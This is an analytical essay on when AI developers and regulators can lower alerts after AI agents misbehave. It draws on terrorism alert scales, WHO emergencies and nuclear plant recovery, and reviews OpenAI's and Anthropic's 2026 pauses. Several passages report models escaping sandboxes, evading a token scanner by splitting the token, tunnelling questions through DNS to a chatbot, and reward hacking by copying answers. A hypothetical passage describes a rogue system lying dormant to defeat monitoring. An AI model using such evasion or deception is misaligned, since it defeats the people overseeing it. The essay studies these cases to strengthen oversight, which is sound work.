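The numerator is the chance that the threat persists and the monitor has missed it every day. The denominator adds the chance that there was nothing left to find. If p is 50 per cent and d is 20 per cent, the probability that the threat persists after ten quiet days is 0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.5), or about 10 per cent. If d is only 2 per cent, it is about 45 per cent.

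| Quiet days | Monitor catches it on 20% of days | Monitor catches it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 12% |

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If staff had thought the threat 90 per cent likely to persist, ten quiet days with the better monitor would lower their estimate to 49 per cent.

The formula treats each day as an independent chance to catch the threat, which is often too optimistic. Suppose staff think the monitor is equally likely to catch this kind of behaviour on 40 per cent of days or to miss it every time. The average daily chance of catching it is still 20 per cent. But ten quiet days reduce the probability of a threat from 50 to only 33 per cent, and it stays there however long staff wait, because the remaining doubt is about whether the monitor can detect the behaviour at all.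 A company can reduce that doubt by staging harmless imitations of the behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. This works for behaviour that staff have seen before, but much less well for behaviour they have to imagine.

### The cost of waiting

Staff can use the probability to decide when to stand down. If L is the loss from lowering the alert while the threat persists, and C is the cost of staying on alert for the next period, they should stand down when

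q × L < C

Suppose standing down early would cost $20 million if the threat persists, and each extra week on alert costs $1 million. Staff should then lower the alert once the probability that the threat persists is below 5 per cent. If that probability starts at 50 per cent, it would take 14 quiet days with the better monitor to reach that point, at a cost of $2 million.

With the weaker monitor, the company would have to wait 146 days and spend about $21 million, more than the loss it was trying to avoid. The rule works well only if each week of waiting brings in enough evidence. With a monitor this weak, the company should instead spend the money on searching for the fault or on a better monitor.

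If an early stand-down could cost $10 billion and a week on alert still costs $1 million, the rule requires the probability to fall below 0.01 per cent. By the formula, that takes 42 quiet days with the better monitor. But if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the monitor cannot detect the threat at all, the probability stays at about 1 per cent, a hundred times too high, however long the quiet lasts. Staff then need direct evidence that they have removed the threat.

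In a real incident, both L and C are guesses, and they should include other people's losses. A developer that counts only its own lost revenue in C and its own legal costs in L may get a very different answer from one that also counts losses to its customers and to the owners of systems its agents could attack.

### Lowering by steps

A company can lift precautions in stages, giving agents back one ability at a time and watching them more closely for a while after each change. After a break-out, for example, agents might first work offline, then reach a short list of approved websites, and finally use the network as before. OpenAI took a first step of this kind when it resumed training in October 2026 without internet access.

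The count of quiet days should restart each time staff restore one of the agent's abilities. An agent that misuses the network cannot do so while it is offline, so ten quiet days offline are almost no evidence about how it will behave online. Restoring one ability at a time also helps staff find the cause if the trouble returns.

Another way to take small steps is to restore the ability to only a few agents. This limits the damage but also slows learning. Suppose 1,000 agents are running and, if the problem remains, the monitor would catch at least one of them misbehaving on a fifth of days. If the company reconnects only 50, the daily chance of a catch drops to about 1.1 per cent. Ten quiet days then reduce a 50 per cent probability that the problem remains to only 47 per cent.

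The closer monitoring makes up for this. With 50 agents, people may be able to read every record, which would be impossible with 1,000. If this makes staff about twenty times as likely to notice misbehaviour in any one agent, the daily chance of catching it returns to around 20 per cent. The company may therefore learn very little from a step without extra monitoring, however smoothly it goes.

Reconnecting agents in steps is less useful when one agent can do nearly as much harm as a thousand, for example by copying itself to an outside server. The company would then want to fix the fault before reconnecting any agents. If the behaviour returns after a step, going back one level may not be enough, because staff have just learnt that their explanation was wrong. A safer default is to return to full precautions and investigate again.

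### Removing the threat before lifting containment

Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment too early, so he makes removing the threat a separate stage between containment and recovery. A runaway system that has lost its networks, computers or power may still survive in a dormant or confined form.

An alert about an accident may be simple to lower. If thousands of agents have been triggering one another, engineers can shut down the mechanism they use to coordinate, then confirm in an isolated environment that the loop is gone. But Gruetzemacher expects some accidents to be much harder to fix, with no clear line between them and the easy ones.

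A hostile system could defeat any rule based on quiet days by staying inactive until the alert is lowered. In Gruetzemacher's example of dormant copies on consumer devices, a small program reads news stories and messages for signs that people are relaxing containment. It then reassembles the system, which now knows how its first attempt failed. Monitors have nothing to detect during containment, so d is zero in the formula above, and a 50 per cent probability stays at 50 per cent after ten days or ten years. The example is speculative, and the reassembled system might be extremely slow. But a system could make quiet days equally uninformative just by waiting for its restrictions to end, which takes much less ability than hiding copies around the world.

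Gruetzemacher discusses two hypothetical ways to find what is left of a rogue AI system. One, suggested by Vermeer at RAND, an American research organisation, is to use another AI to hunt for it. This AI would probably need as much freedom as the rogue system, so people would then have to bring a second powerful system back under control. The other is to release simple programs that compete with the rogue system for computing power, which might expose it.

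The main objection is that people may never be able to prove they have removed the threat, because a search cannot rule out hidden copies in places nobody has searched. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the only sure method is to leave some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence. He thinks leaders would be unlikely to accept such measures unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's survival.

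Containment also does more damage the longer it lasts. If a shutdown has interrupted food and medicine, the harm from staying on alert grows every day and will at some point exceed the expected harm from a small remaining risk. A rule that forbids any relaxation before complete verification would then do more harm than good. Gruetzemacher allows recovery to begin while the system is only contained, although he expects it to be harder.

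Gruetzemacher's diagnostic "safe mode" for systems returning from a halt is the most practical part of the answer, because it lets people regain some useful service without fully trusting the system. Data centres, for example, might be able to start up in a safe mode. But safe mode is meant to last until verification is complete, and Gruetzemacher treats verification as largely outside the framework's scope. The framework therefore has no test for when safe mode can end, so safe mode may become permanent by default.

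The problem is easier to manage for an incident inside one company. Staff can list the machines and accounts that the agent could reach, search the ones that have good logs, and rebuild the rest from clean copies. They can then state exactly what they have checked, which is a more useful condition for standing down than a general claim that the threat has gone. If the agent reached the open internet, the list will have gaps, and the company should keep some precautions for longer.

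### The American terrorism scale

For decades, officials using older alert systems have had to lower alerts without proof of safety. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (March 2002) introduced a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism in the United States. Green meant a low risk of attack, blue general, yellow significant, orange high and red severe. The directive listed four questions for judging a threat, including how credible and how specific the information was. It required reviews "at regular intervals" but set no deadline or conditions for lowering the level.

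The national level started at yellow and never dropped to either of the two lower colours. The government raised or lowered it 17 times between 2002 and 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. A chronology from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives the reasons for each change.

| Time at orange | Where | Days | Main reasons for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
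| September 2002 | Whole country | 14 | The 11 September anniversary had passed, and officials had disrupted possible plots |
| February 2003 | Whole country | 20 | The Hajj pilgrimage had ended, and officials had acted on the threat |
| March to April 2003 | Whole country | 30 | A review of intelligence |
| May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | There were fewer warning signs, and a holiday was over |
| December 2003 to January 2004 | Whole country | 19 | The threat had diminished, and the holidays were over |
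| August to November 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | 101 | Permanent protection was in place |
| July to August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | Long-term protection was in place |
| From August 2006 | Commercial aviation | Over 4 years | Still at orange in November 2010 |

The national alerts mostly ended when a dangerous date had passed. The two alerts for finance and mass transit ended because lasting precautions had replaced temporary ones. An AI company can likewise end an alert once it has permanently closed the route its agents used to reach the internet, even though the agents might still try to escape.

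An alert with no deadline can stay in place for years, as the aviation alert did. Flights from Britain were at red for three days in August 2006, after the British authorities foiled a plot to blow up airliners. Aviation in general went to orange at the same time, and a DHS web page still listed it at orange in November 2010. Airport staff can learn little about the current danger from a level that has not changed in four years.

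In 2009 a government task force reviewed the scale. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records its members' sense that the level went up without there necessarily being a system for bringing it down. The members discussed whether the level should fall automatically or in response to triggers. The council's chairman, William Webster, said the burden should be on those who wanted to keep it raised. The task force also wanted blue to replace yellow as the normal level.

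The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reports a more specific recommendation, to lower the level within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it raised. Only two of the five national alerts had ended that quickly, but the other three had lasted just 19 to 30 days, so the rule would have made officials give reasons without requiring them to act very differently. It would have affected the aviation alert much more.

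Officials have good reason to avoid the lowest level of such a scale, because whoever declares a "low risk" will get the blame for the next attack, while few people will blame anyone for leaving the level at yellow. Two cabinet members warned in a joint statement, reproduced in *Threat Level Returned to Yellow* (2003), that a lower level did not mean the danger had passed. An AI company can reduce this problem by defining its normal state as one in which ordinary precautions apply, without claiming that its models are safe.

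### Alerts with an end date

The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colour-coded alerts in 2011, gives every alert an end date. DHS's *NTAS Process* (2011) explains that threat information typically goes out of date. Officials periodically assess the precautions and decide whether to change, extend or end the alert. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* adds that they can cancel an alert early, and that they send out the cancellation the same way as the original warning.

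An alert with an end date can still be renewed many times. Security Magazine reports that the department's seventh bulletin since January 2021 replaced one that was about to expire and again described a heightened threat. The threat may have lasted that long, but if renewing an alert takes only a new date on a similar document, the deadline does little to make anyone reconsider whether the alert is still needed.

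An alert can also fail in the opposite way, by ending when nobody is paying attention. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of attacks linked to the conflict with Iran and expired on 22 September 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. In the HSToday opinion article *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), the security consultant Charles Sowell criticised the department for issuing no new warning. The department's alert website carried a notice that nobody was actively managing it because of a lapse in funding. Salon (2026) reported in mid-March that there were still no current advisories.

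The September expiry may have been right, since the fighting had stopped months earlier. The failure came in February, when the public could not tell whether officials saw no need for a warning or had nobody available to write one. A system with end dates should show when someone last reviewed the situation, even when no alert is in force.

Terrorist plots often have dates attached, so a tip about a holiday attack may be obsolete once the holiday has passed. An AI fault usually has no such date, and a faulty model stays faulty until someone changes it. Developers also have an incentive to see an alert lowered, because they can then return their product to use, whereas a security official risks blame for lowering one.

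End dates suit warnings that a developer or government sends to others, because recipients need to know when to stop acting on old information. A restriction on a faulty agent should instead stay in place until someone lifts it. It should have a review date, by which someone must either lift it or explain why it is still necessary. If nobody responds by then, the restriction stays and the decision goes to a more senior person.

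### Ending a health emergency

The WHO separates ending an emergency from ending the measures that go with it. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", with advice from a committee of outside experts. The committee also advises on when to end the emergency (WHO, 2023). WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) also allow the affected country to propose ending it.

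COVID-19 had this status from January 2020 to May 2023. In January 2023 the director-general kept it in force, although the committee thought the pandemic was probably at a turning point, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2023). He ended it in May, after the committee pointed to falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high immunity, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). These were trends, and no fixed threshold ended the emergency automatically.

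The declaration has no expiry date, but the WHO's temporary recommendations to countries lapse after three months unless it renews them. When the COVID-19 emergency ended, the WHO advised countries to keep following the temporary recommendations during the transition to long-term management. It then issued standing recommendations. The regulations set no time limit for these, according to the American Society of International Law's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, but the director-general gave them end dates. At the time of the article, these were 30 April 2025 for COVID-19 and 20 August 2024 for mpox.

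Mpox shows why it can be useful to keep some measures after an emergency. The WHO ended its first mpox emergency in May 2023 and declared another on 14 August 2024, when a new strain was spreading in central Africa. The standing recommendations from the first emergency were not due to expire for another six days, so countries still had advice between the two emergencies. The new strain had changed the danger, so the second declaration does not prove that the first emergency ended too early.

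An emergency can last for years despite three-month limits. The WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and was still extending it more than eleven years later. Polio was still spreading, so the extensions may well have been justified, but a declaration that has lasted that long no longer signals a sudden event.

An AI company could likewise give each precaution its own review date. It might end the alert and let its responders return to normal work, but keep extra monitoring for another three months. Staff would have to justify the monitoring separately, but could keep it without prolonging the whole alert.

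The WHO had better evidence than an AI developer is likely to have. Many countries counted deaths and hospital admissions in different ways, so an error in one place would not have hidden the trend. In an AI incident, most of the evidence may be in one company's logs. Immunity also tends to build up as a disease spreads, which makes later infections less dangerous on average, but an unrepaired model does not become safer by misbehaving many times. A model might also behave well only until restrictions are lifted, which a virus cannot do.

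### From reactor emergency to recovery

American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes: an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Each class has conditions fixed in advance, such as the loss of particular safety systems or barriers. An operator can lower the class when the conditions for it no longer hold and the plant meets its own requirements for lowering it.

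Nuclear plants usually end the worst emergencies directly rather than lowering them one class at a time. Guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, recommends that a plant end the emergency and go into recovery after a general emergency, or after a site area emergency with long-term damage. The lower classes describe less serious faults, so they would not fit a plant whose reactor core is still wrecked after the danger has receded. Stepping down through them would also require a new notification each time.

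Recovering from a nuclear emergency involves different tasks from responding to it, and American nuclear plants must plan for recovery in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 safety guide on ending nuclear emergencies sets conditions for moving from response to recovery. Among other things, the source of the radiation must be under control, with no further significant release expected, and officials must understand people's exposure. They must also assess what could still go wrong, adapt their emergency plans to it, and consult the people affected.

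A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave. He withdrew the advice on 9 April because officials no longer expected a dangerous release. That was a much easier condition to meet than having the reactor repaired or dismantled, and the clean-up continued until 1993.

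AI companies could use a recovery state like this for serious incidents. After an agent has broken into another company's systems, the emergency might end once staff have cut off its access and replaced the stolen credentials. A recovery team would then audit the agent's actions, help the victim and test the repair, while the agent stayed offline. Without a separate recovery state, the company would have to either keep emergency responders occupied for months at a lower alert level or treat the recovery as normal work, which would be easy to abandon.

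The comparison is weakest on measurement. Plant staff can read temperature, pressure and radiation from instruments, and they don't have to consider whether the reactor is trying to mislead them, as investigators might with an AI model. They also know how fast part of the danger will fade. Iodine-131, one of the main hazards after a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so less than a thousandth is left after 80 days. A faulty AI model stays just as dangerous until someone repairs it.

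## Whether developers can credibly reset their own alerts

When OpenAI resumed work after several incidents in 2026, it judged for itself whether its repairs to the faulty models had worked. Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, asks whether the laboratory that lost control should be the only one to decide. A developer may well decide correctly, but its reset is credible only if outsiders have good reason to think it would have kept the alert in place if the danger had remained.

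### The case for self-reset

The developer has the logs, the model and the people who designed the test. Outsiders usually have less to work with. According to Charnock and colleagues, when METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack, they could not question the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

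Developers also know their own systems. After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. An outsider would first have had to learn what each workload did and which services it needed.

Waiting for outsiders can also be expensive. If each day on alert costs $1 million, a review team that needs three weeks to sign contracts, get access and read the logs adds $21 million. Customers who depend on the model lose those three weeks too. A developer that lowers an alert too early can raise it again within minutes, without asking anybody.

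### The case against it

In the days after an incident, the developer is under financial and competitive pressure to settle on an explanation, preferably one that lets work continue. Its staff can reach a preliminary conclusion faster than anyone else, and they should. But verifying that conclusion requires someone outside the company who can examine the evidence and reject the conclusion.

Outsiders also cannot tell a careful reset from a careless one. Suppose two companies each announce that they have fixed a fault and tested the repair, but one tested it for three weeks and the other for an afternoon. The announcements read the same, so the careful company gets no credit for the extra work, and its managers may question whether it is worth paying for.

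A developer can also wrongly reset its own alert without being dishonest. ZenML's *Autonomous AI Agent Security Incident* reports that when OpenAI's engineers repaired the package store in early July, they also cleared the message board the agents had been using. The agents set it up again on 8 July, within days of the restart. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew the repair was inadequate. A reviewer who had not worked on the repair might have asked why the agents were leaving one another messages.

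Repairing a sandbox can leave the model's own tendencies unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. In one example, an agent exploited a vulnerability to access the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. A company that has spent weeks strengthening its sandbox may be reluctant to re-examine how it trains its models.

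### What would deter a false reset

Suppose a company knows that a danger remains but is tempted to reset the alert anyway. If it cares only about money, a penalty deters it when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that someone catches the false reset, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by resuming early. With a gain of $20 million and a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $80 million.

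A gain of that size is plausible. Experts consulted for Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing OpenAI used just to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. The gain could also be much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose about $600 million in sales if an alert took all its products off the market for 11 days.

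| Gain from a false reset | Penalty needed if the chance of being caught is 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| $600 million | $6 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

*The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on voluntary disclosure, points out that California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At a 25 per cent chance of being caught, a single maximum fine deters only violations worth less than $250,000 to the company. The EU AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, enough to deter violations worth less than $150 million at the same chance of being caught. The European maximum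 would therefore be more than enough in the $20 million case, but not in the one where all products were off the market.

Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes a premature reset an offence in itself. SB 53's fines apply when a large developer fails to report an incident, makes certain false statements about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework. A company that reset an alert too early without doing any of these would owe no fine under SB 53. European officials would likewise have to show that the company had breached a duty under the EU AI Act, and they might fine it much less than the maximum.

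Reputational damage and legal liability add to the penalty. Suppose a company caught in a false reset would pay a $1 million fine, lose $30 million in business and owe its victims $20 million, for a total of $51 million. With a 25 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost is $12.75 million, which is less than the $20 million gain. If the chance rises to 40 per cent, the expected cost is $20.4 million, just enough to deter the company.

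Victims can sue only if they know what happened. Anthropic searched its records after the July attack and found three organisations whose systems its models had entered. *The Courtesy Regime* reports that two of them had not noticed. Three cases are too few to estimate how often victims notice, but they suggest that neither a company nor the public can count on victims to catch what the company's models have done.

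Concern for reputation can even encourage false resets. OpenAI and Anthropic both received bad publicity for incidents they had disclosed. *The Courtesy Regime* contrasts this with a British government evaluation that recorded 19 unsanctioned events. Two involved OpenAI's models, and the other 17 involved a laboratory that nobody has named and whose reputation did not suffer. If publicly keeping an alert in place costs a company $10 million in reputation, the gain from a false reset rises from $20 million to $30 million. With a 25 per cent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it then rises from $80 million to $120 million.

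Raising the chance of being caught is probably more useful than raising the fine. If an inspector raised that chance from 25 to 80 per cent, the penalty needed to offset a $20 million gain would fall from $80 million to $25 million. Inspection also helps with honest mistakes like the one in early July, which no fine could have deterred because nobody knew they were making it.

### If only outsiders can reset an alert

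The best argument for leaving developers some control over resetting alerts is that they also decide whether to raise them. If raising an alert means somebody else decides when they can restart, they have a reason to describe a strange event as a software fault and carry on.

Suppose staff find an odd log entry. If it reflects a real break-out, the company will lose $50 million unless it raises an alert. Each day on alert costs $1 million. If staff can check the entry and reset the alert themselves in two days, the alert costs $2 million and is worth raising if the chance of a real break-out is above 4 per cent. If an outside review adds ten days, the alert costs $12 million and the chance has to be above 24 per cent. A company that thinks the chance is 10 per cent would therefore raise the alert if its staff could reset it themselves, but not if it had to wait for the outside review.

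This problem is worst for near misses and doubtful signals, because few people know about them and they are easy to explain away. It is less serious once agents have broken into another company's systems, since the victim may already have evidence. The authority to reset an alert can therefore depend on what has happened. Staff might be free to cancel any alert they raise on suspicion, but need outside consent once they have confirmed that an agent reached someone else's system or disabled a monitor. The event itself would trigger the duty to get consent, so the company could not avoid it by declining to call the event an alert.

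A deadline for the reviewer also helps. If the outside review in the example had to finish within two days, the alert would cost $4 million and be worth raising whenever the chance was above 8 per cent. The company that puts the chance at 10 per cent would then raise the alert. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the decision could go to a more senior official. The alert should not reset automatically, because a developer could then end it by answering the reviewer's questions slowly.

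Finally, the law can be more lenient with a company that raises its own alert than with one that hides an incident. Otherwise, strict rules for resetting alerts mainly punish the companies that raise them. A regulator could, for example, reduce the fine for a fault the company reported and increase it for one that somebody else discovered.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI has described four occasions in 2026 when it stopped work because of its models' behaviour and later resumed it, including the failed restart of early July. The other three show how its evidence changed over the year.

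| Work that resumed | Stated condition | Evidence OpenAI published | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-horizon model, before 20 July | None announced in advance | A replay of some earlier cases, without figures | None mentioned |
| Training of its latest models, August | Hardened environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | A description of the new controls | None mentioned in the August announcement |
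| Training and internal use of its most advanced models, 1 October | Repairs after internal attacks on the sandbox; no internet access for now | An account of the flaws its agents had found | Evaluators had reviewed an earlier monitoring system but had not verified the fixes |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner spotted an access token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program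 was running.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then recreated a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. On that basis, it restored limited access.

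OpenAI's examples of low severity are useful because readers can disagree with them. In one, the model looked for a missing resource by logging in to the same user's other machines, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that neither did much harm, but an outside reviewer might well have rated the attempt to enter other employees' machines as more severe, which could have delayed the restart.

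The announcement does not give the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught, and OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat what it did before. The company reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since access resumed. The announcement came out on 20 July, the day OpenAI's responders connected the company's agents to the Hugging Face attack. The attack shows how much can happen inside a company without the company observing it, though it doesn't prove anything about the restored model.

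### OpenAI's August and September pauses

In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the extended monitoring would add roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it monitored. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met the condition. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

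The September pause began after a model in training got a message out of its sandbox. According to Zinner, the model was trying to identify the author of a blog post, but its search tool was returning irrelevant results. It found it could still reach the service that translates website names into network addresses, and used that service to pass questions to a public chatbot. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, four of which asked how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

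Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors quickly caught a model's escape from its sandbox, but an automatic shutdown system failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. To restart credibly, OpenAI therefore had to repair the shutdown system as well as the sandbox.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, and announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had set teams of AI agents to attack its own sandboxes. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had an outside connection, such as logging and authentication. They also escaped from virtual machines, the simulated computers that keep an agent away from the real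 one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the agents exchanged messages by manipulating a processor's memory cache and timing how long data took to load.

This is better evidence than a replay, because the attackers were looking for new routes and OpenAI published failures as well as successes. Outsiders can confirm a little of this evidence. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and its maintainers have published a record of the flaw. The record confirms that the flaw existed, but not that OpenAI's training environment is now secure.

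OpenAI's own conclusion is also narrow. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents might still have a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on the shutdown system that failed in September. The company reported improving that system, and could make the claim more convincing by staging an escape with an outside observer present.

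OpenAI announced the restart 22 days after it happened, so the public could not question it beforehand. But the company kept its models offline and had them practise on a stored copy of web pages, so outsiders have to trust it less for this step than if it had restored the models' internet access.

### Anthropic's halts and its earlier pledge

Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By then it had published the results of a search of 141,006 past evaluation runs, which had uncovered its three break-ins. According to *The Courtesy Regime*, the break-ins happened because an evaluation partner had mistakenly left environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told the environments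 were isolated.

The search is good evidence of why Anthropic needed to stop, but to show whether it was safe to resume, someone would have to try to reach the internet from inside each repaired environment. An outside engineer could do this without learning much about the model. Less seems to be public about the terms on which Anthropic resumed work than about OpenAI's restarts, so outsiders have little to judge the decision by.

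In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge would also have restricted resets, because outsiders could have held the company to that standard when it restarted. Anthropic still chose to pause work that summer, but without the pledge it was freer to set the terms for restarting.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised independent evaluators access like that of an employee. Charnock and colleagues note that Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. The pledges, as Charnock and colleagues describe them, concern access, and a right to examine a company's safeguards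 doesn't include a right to stop the company from restarting.

A pilot review at OpenAI shows how much depends on the terms set for outside evaluators. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

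OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October. By then the company's most advanced training had been running for three weeks. The review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so it could not serve as a check on the October restart even if the evaluators had confirmed every patch.

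The same two organisations had better terms when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* still rejected the word "independent", because OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access in future. The objection fairly describes OpenAI's power, but it does not show that METR changed any finding to please the company.

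Outsiders can also review evidence without visiting the developer. In *A review of investigating the consequences of accidentally*, a Redwood researcher assessed what OpenAI had published about a training error and mostly agreed with its analysis. Such a review is quick and cheap, and a developer could ask for one before it resets an alert. The reviewer could assess more if the developer separated its observations from its inferences, listed the explanations it had not ruled out, and recorded any disagreement among its staff.

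Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and test whether corrective measures still work. Quarterly reports are too slow for an alert that may end in 11 days. A resident evaluator could check a specific repair within that time, if the agreement let her publish a short finding before the restart.

### Davis-Besse

Under American nuclear regulation, the company that ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio could not approve the plant's restart itself after workers found damage to the reactor in March 2002. Leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and only a thin inner lining of stainless steel still held back the high-pressure coolant.

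The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred the plant from restarting without the agency's approval. It set up a special panel, published a checklist of conditions, and held regular public meetings near the plant. The company did the repairs and tests, and NRC inspectors checked them. The checklist covered the company's management and safety culture as well as the damaged lid, because staff had missed or explained away signs of the leak for years. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 and ordered yearly outside assessments for five years.

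A developer could likewise do the technical work while someone else held the authority to reset the alert. A similar checklist would also have helped in OpenAI's case, because outsiders could have compared each condition with the evidence. But the NRC had resident inspectors, detailed technical standards and decades of experience with the same kind of reactor. No regulator has the equivalent for AI models, which may change more in two years than a reactor does in its lifetime.

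Davis-Besse also shows that a regulator can be too lenient. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted plants at risk of this kind of damage to inspect their reactors by the end of the year, and they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. They then let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The company had also given the NRC inaccurate information about its earlier inspections.

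It eventually paid a fine of $5.45 million and $28 million to settle a criminal case. The long shutdown cost it about $600 million. Penalties of about $33 million would not deter a company that expected to save hundreds of millions by staying open, even if it were certain to be caught.

### The British terrorism threat level

Britain separates the people who judge a threat from those who decide what to do about it. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), a group of analysts from the police, intelligence agencies and government departments, sets the threat level for international terrorism without needing ministers' approval. Ministers and the police decide on the protective measures.

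JTAC can raise and lower the threat level quickly. It raised the level to critical, the highest of five, on 23 May 2017, the day after the Manchester Arena bombing, and lowered it on 27 May, after police had made a series of arrests. It could make that independent decision within four days largely because its analysts were already at work and saw new intelligence as it came in. A review body formed only after an AI incident would spend most of that time arranging access.

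JTAC gets its information from its own member organisations, whereas an AI evaluator relies on the company it is assessing. JTAC's decisions also cannot take anyone's product off the market. The same division of work would still suit AI alerts. Evaluators could judge whether the danger persists, and the company could then choose, within the limits of that judgement, which training runs to resume.

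### Comparing the options

These six options differ mainly in who can refuse a reset. The ratings are judgements and assume the relevant body already exists and has access.

| Who decides | Speed | Independence | Expertise | Effect on raising alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, with published evidence | Hours to days | Low | High | Discourages them little |
| A separate internal team | Hours to days | Low to moderate | High | Discourages them little |
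| The board | Days | Moderate | Low | Some managers may avoid involving it |
| Embedded evaluators | Days | Moderate | Fairly high | Some discouragement |
| Developer and evaluators jointly | Days, or longer if they disagree | Fairly high | High | Some discouragement |
| A regulator | Weeks to years | High, but open to lobbying | Low at present | Strong discouragement unless hiding an incident costs more |

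A developer needs to at least publish its evidence for any reset that affects outsiders, which takes little effort. This works best if the developer states the conditions for a reset before testing the repair, since otherwise it can choose conditions that the repair already meets.

An internal team is useful if it did not build the model or the fix and if its managers are not responsible for the launch. It can catch the kind of mistake that let the agents return in July, but it can't do much about pressure that affects the whole company. Outsiders also have no more reason to believe its conclusion than the chief executive's.

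A board can overrule managers, but directors usually know only what those managers tell them. The directors could ask an embedded evaluator for a separate opinion, which would make their consent to resetting an alert much more valuable.

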